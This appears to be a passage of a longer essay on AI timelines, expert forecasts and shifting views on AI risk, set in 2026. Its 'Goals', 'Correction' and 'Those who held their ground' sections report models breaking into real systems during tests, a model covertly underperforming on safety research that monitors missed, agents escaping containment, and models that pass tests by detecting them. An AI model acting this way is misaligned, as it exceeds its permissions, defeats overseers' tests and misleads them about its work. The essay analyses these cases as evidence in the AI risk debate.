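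On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The next day the community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified Alpöge's proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Muehlhauser and Bostrom had chosen the same problem as a harmless goal for an imaginary superintelligence.

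Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the AI had human help. But a month earlier, an Anthropic model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, in less than exponential time, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many proofs that other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). AI has already produced results of this standard, more than thirty years before the forecast date, though it may not yet do such work routinely.

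Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its first months, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge's proof came about a year after the forecast.

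The institute also asked the panel about AI progress in general. One question described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human programmer, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that it was the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario happening by 2030, but corrected its wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

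On this panel, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Economists did not appear more doubtful than people in the AI industry. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

The 2022 tournament gives the best direct comparison of the two camps, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. On three other tests of AI, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts' probabilities for the actual results were also 2 to 3.5 times as high as the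 superforecasters'.

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, made larger errors. But across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

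Participants who did well on the short-range questions were as worried about the long-range risks as those who did badly. Correctly predicting the Olympiad result is some reason to trust a person's forecasts about next year's AI systems, but not yet their forecasts about extinction.

AI's record is less impressive outside mathematics. Slate Star Codex noted that the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the automation of their own work to take about 80 years. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is much faster progress than the 80-year forecast implied, but the agents are still far from replacing OpenAI's research staff.

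Freelance work shows a similar pattern. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real paid projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent on the same index for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Physical work is further behind. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

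Kurzweil's date may still prove a little early, particularly if AGI is defined to include physical work. Brooks's date can now be right only if progress slows dramatically for a very long time. The same is true of Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which depended on the problem being centuries away.

A few results could settle the rest of the argument about timing within years. One is an AI that does most of the work of improving AI; OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Another is agents that complete nearly all the projects on something like the Remote Labor Index. If scores stopped rising for several years despite continued investment, Brooks's warning that fast growth can run out would look much more credible. The tournament's own test is whether Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts gave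 it 9 per cent.

### Goals

Faster progress makes it more urgent to know whether capable systems will do what their makers want. In the 2010s the two sides had almost only imaginary machines to argue about, but now there are real ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, discounting signs that the systems were real. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

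A sceptic can fairly reply that Anthropic's models were pursuing a task people had set them, with access people had given them by mistake, and that the company found no attempt to hide what they did. Their behaviour looks more reckless than ambitious. One respondent in Field's survey wrote that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives", and nothing in the Anthropic incidents contradicts that.

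But Russell's coffee robot has no ambitions either, so anyone who makes this reply has accepted most of his argument. The OpenAI case is harder to explain as excessive zeal, because nobody had told the model to do the work badly.

Neither report describes a system with a lasting plan of its own, or one that gathered power because power is useful for almost anything. In his argument about instrumental goals, Bostrom predicts that sufficiently capable systems will gather power for this reason, at least to some degree. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration did not regard this prediction as meaningless, since they said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the things most likely to change their minds.

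To persuade them, a system would probably have to take more access or resources than its job required, or resist being stopped, on many unrelated tasks and without anyone prompting it to. If it kept doing so after its developers had trained it not to, "malfunction" would no longer describe its behavior very well.

It would be good evidence against the worried side if agents instead worked unsupervised for months, became far more capable, and did these things less and less often. They would also have to behave equally well when they had no reason to think anyone was checking. The worried participants said they would learn most from progress in alignment research, which addresses the same question of whether training can reliably produce such behaviour.

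### Correction

People can live with machines that sometimes pursue the wrong goal if somebody notices and fixes the fault. Field's survey suggests that this is where the disagreement is widest. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
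| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups hardly differed over whether the drives would emerge, but they differed a great deal over the off switch. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents just seven people and is weak evidence on its own. But the same pattern appears in a larger comparison, where respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average and those who never wanted anyone to build it rated it 1.8.

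The events of 2026 partly support each side. Brooks expected the early failures to be small enough to learn from, and so far he has been right. The developers found the faults described above, published them and started work on them, and nobody had lost control of anything important. But OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the model's poor work on safety research. It came to light because staff had seen the model abandoning solutions that worked, and the company did not find the exact cause. Staff may not notice the next fault, particularly once AI does more research than people can read.

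It is also hard to learn much from a system that passes its tests. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous fault. A sound model passes their tests 95 per cent of the time. If a faulty one would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 5.5 per cent.

But if a faulty model can usually detect a test and behaves well, passing 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 9.5 per cent, and the developers have learned almost nothing. This is a weaker and more realistic form of Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the system only has to behave differently when it detects a test and needs no master plan.

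So the most useful evidence would show how well tests find faults. One team could build a hidden fault into a model, and a second team could try to find it without being told what it was. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, LeCun and Pinker's faith in ordinary engineering would have firm support. If its success rate fell with each generation, developers would be releasing systems whose faults they could no longer expect to find. Neither result would prove anything about a machine far beyond human ability, but before building one, people would know whether the tests were becoming less reliable.

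The METR question from 2023 is a cruder test of the same kind. The sceptics said in advance that they would be more worried if someone found dangerous abilities, and the worried group said they would be less worried if nobody had found any by 2030.

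## Who later changed position, and the reasons they gave

Hinton and Bengio both told Ford in 2018 that people should worry about other things, but by the middle of 2023 both had changed their minds. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for their work on deep learning, had not. All three understood the technology and saw the same new systems, so their reasons matter more than how many of them took each side.

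### What Bengio gave up

Bengio's earlier view depended mainly on his belief that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, as he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing and data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

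He had also once suggested that AI might stall at about the human level, but now accepted Hinton's argument that a machine using the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. An ordinary gigabit connection between computers carries about 25 million times as much, which lets many copies of a system study different material and pool what they learn. This is a good reason to expect such a machine to know more than any person, though it doesn't show how much better its plans would be.

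His third change concerned control. He started reading about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He had not paid the question enough attention before, and his view changed because of this reading rather than an experiment.

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument but still thought the danger was far in the future. Russell always insisted that his case didn't depend on when the danger would arrive, but Bengio's response depended almost entirely on that. Because he thought the problem was centuries away, he saw no reason to check whether anyone could solve it.

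He thinks he was also slow to change his mind because it is painful to suspect that one's life's work may be destructive. In 2023 he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. He admits that his new view may be biased too.

### What Hinton gave up

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton's stated reasons included his age and a change of mind about digital intelligence.

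In 2018 Hinton expected neural networks to remain much worse than people at reasoning. Then Google's language model PaLM explained why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he says in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He concluded that digital intelligence might be a better kind than ours. He had told Ford that advanced AI would be a community of systems learning from one another, and he later cited how easily machines share knowledge as one of his main reasons for fearing them.

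His timeline changed less than Bengio's. He had estimated that a machine that could pass a long Turing test was 10 to 100 years away. According to Technology Times, he later expected the critical moment in 5 to 20 years, but would not rule out one or two years, or a hundred.

Deseret News reported in May 2023 that Hinton doubted whether people could control machines cleverer than themselves. He knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. This argument is close to Russell and Bostrom's comparison with apes, and is open to the same objection from Pinker, that it assumes machines will want something we need. Hinton told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, so he had not previously weighed the argument and rejected it.

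### Where the two stand in 2026

Their views have since diverged somewhat. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin". In 2023 he had felt desperate because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI". This system would be trained to make honest predictions about the world, would have no goals of its own, and would not try to please its users. He argues that without goals it would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. It could help scientists or check the work of AI systems that take actions.

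This research programme applies Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy. Its weakness, which Bengio himself described in 2023, is that people could easily turn a system that only talks into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He does not think a technical fix is enough, and has given LawZero a board to help stop its work from becoming "a tool of domination". He has revised his view of whether control is possible, but still worries that companies are building a different kind of AI.

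Hinton is more alarmed. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, and thinks people have only a couple of years to adapt. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called this figure unscientific and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang's complaint is a fair reason not to treat the number as a measurement. But in his 2018 forecast about conversation, Hinton was wrong because he underestimated AI, and that is little reason to worry less.

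On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The next month, Hinton told Channel 4 News that he saw a "significant chance" of extermination and wanted AI development to slow down. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he also doubts Anthropic's argument that careful companies must keep developing AI in case China gets there first.

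### Those who held their ground

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" containment and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked.

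Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the same incident very differently. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei could be right even if the containment was poor. Better containment would prevent a repeat only if engineers could keep improving it faster than the systems learned to escape.

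In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun repeated his old argument that AI improves gradually, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear. According to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said present systems only reproduce existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, because they are two of the main skills needed to improve AI.

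Ng kept his conclusion but changed his argument. In 2015 he argued that the danger was remote. In April 2023 he and LeCun held a public conversation opposing a pause in AI development. That October he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Such a motive would not show whether the danger is real.

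Brooks has publicly graded his dated forecasts every January, which few people on either side have done. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog and still rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of.

### How much the conversions are worth

Hinton and Bengio's views are most useful as evidence about timing. They had spent decades learning what neural networks could not do, so their surprise is good evidence that something important had changed. Nobody, including them, has comparable experience of controlling machines smarter than people.

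Other researchers seem to have accepted the first part of Bengio's reasoning without the rest. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey, they came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their median estimate of the danger did not change.

Hinton and Bengio also did not change their minds independently. They reacted to the same few systems, and Bengio took his argument about superhuman capability from a talk by Hinton. Their change went against their interests because it cast doubt on their life's work, which makes it more credible than a warning from someone who had always made a living from warnings. This added credibility is weaker for Bengio now, because his nonprofit takes money from funders concerned with existential risk.

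Reporters also favour a pioneer who turns against the technology over a professor whose view has not changed since 2018. Their coverage can then exaggerate the warning. In *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), the headline has Hinton warning that AI will kill us in three years, but the quotation beneath the photograph is only that these systems are getting smarter than us and that we should really worry.

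### Who would sign what

In March 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so people could sign it without fearing extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it, and in September 2026 he published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), which calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd but says AI carries many real risks.

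On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call for an open-ended ban on superintelligence. The signers ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

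| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altman | No | Yes | No |
| Hassabis | No | Yes | No |
| LeCun | No | No | No |

Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter appeared. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. Gates declined because he doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything, but he signed the extinction statement two months later.

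Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, signed the extinction statement. Both had played down the danger in 2015, so they may have changed their minds. But Horvitz had also said in those years that even a small chance deserved some effort, so he could have signed without changing his view.

Critics said that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that would keep out competitors. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studies AI's present harms, objected to warnings from people who had put billions into the same companies. These criticisms don't explain why professors signed, but they apply better to the executives, because the sentence they signed committed them to nothing. The proposed prohibition would have stopped their main project, and neither Altman nor Hassabis signed it.

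### Builders who warn

By September 2026 some executives were calling for a slowdown that would cost them money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and wanted companies and countries to coordinate the slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He also promised outside evaluators the kind of access his employees have.

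*Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed, saying the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

Musk and Altman both have uneven records. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In November 2026, ten weeks after agreeing with Amodei, he was promoting SpaceX's plans for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Altman complained in 2023 that the pause letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and OpenAI is still trying to automate AI research.

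Company heads who call for a slowdown but don't slow down may be hypocrites, or they may be caught in the race Musk described to the governors in 2017, sincerely wanting everyone to slow down but refusing to do so alone. The way to tell is to look for sacrifices a company makes before its rivals do. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a profitable model if they find something alarming, which would be a large one.

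Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown. He said that every laboratory has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if it causes harm. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he adds that Meta had delayed its own AI agent for several months without first asking everyone else to do the same. This is a reasonable criticism of Amodei. But liability is a weak safeguard against an existential catastrophe, because no court under human control would remain to award damages.

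Zuckerberg's view of the technology has changed a great deal since 2017, though his mood has not. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. He is surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom, and does not understand why anyone who expects AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. To address the danger, he proposes giving everyone superintelligence so that nobody has too much power. CBS News covered the essay in August 2026 in *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*.

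Distributing AI widely is a serious reply to Tufekci's fear of powerful people using AI to control everyone else. It doesn't help with Russell's problem, because a system that nobody can correct is no safer when billions of people have one.

According to Giella, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors. He also criticised others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Zuckerberg had said in September that companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people rather than racing towards self-improvement, so the two agree about what to avoid but differ over whether to sound worried about it.

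### Why personal probabilities are hard to compare

Many of these people have given a figure for their "P(doom)", the chance they put on AI causing an existential catastrophe. Lists of such figures look like poll results, but the speakers were answering different questions:

| Person | Date | Figure (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20 | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades |
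| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10 | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind | October 2026 | 50 | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Bengio | July 2023 | about 20 | It "turns out catastrophic" |
| LeCun | April 2024 | under 0.01 | Less likely than extinction by asteroid |

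Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates may differ more than they appear to. If "the coming decades" means three decades, a steady risk that adds up to 15 per cent is only about 5 per cent per decade, half of Hubinger's minimum. Irving's 50 per cent assumes that superintelligence exists, so someone who shared his view but saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence would put the overall risk at 20 per cent. Bengio's figure included people turning AI against humanity, which Hinton's may not have.

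Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have each given more than one figure for the risk from AI. The two shared the stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at about 20 per cent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 per cent to account for what others thought. If other experts also adjust their figures towards one another's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

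### Heads of government

In 2016 the White House said that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Seven years later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories did not agree to any limits on AI.

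On 13 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called the risk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

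In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" had to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump's tone softened between September and November, but his policy hardly changed. He had already said on 13 September that "we could put guardrails", and both then and in November he gave the race with China as the reason for keeping them light. Hinton thought Trump understood "almost nothing" about AI, but even a president who understood it perfectly could refuse to slow down alone, for the same reason that company heads do.

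Hinton was due to warn an informal EU summit about superintelligence on 13 November. Four days earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which had both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta.
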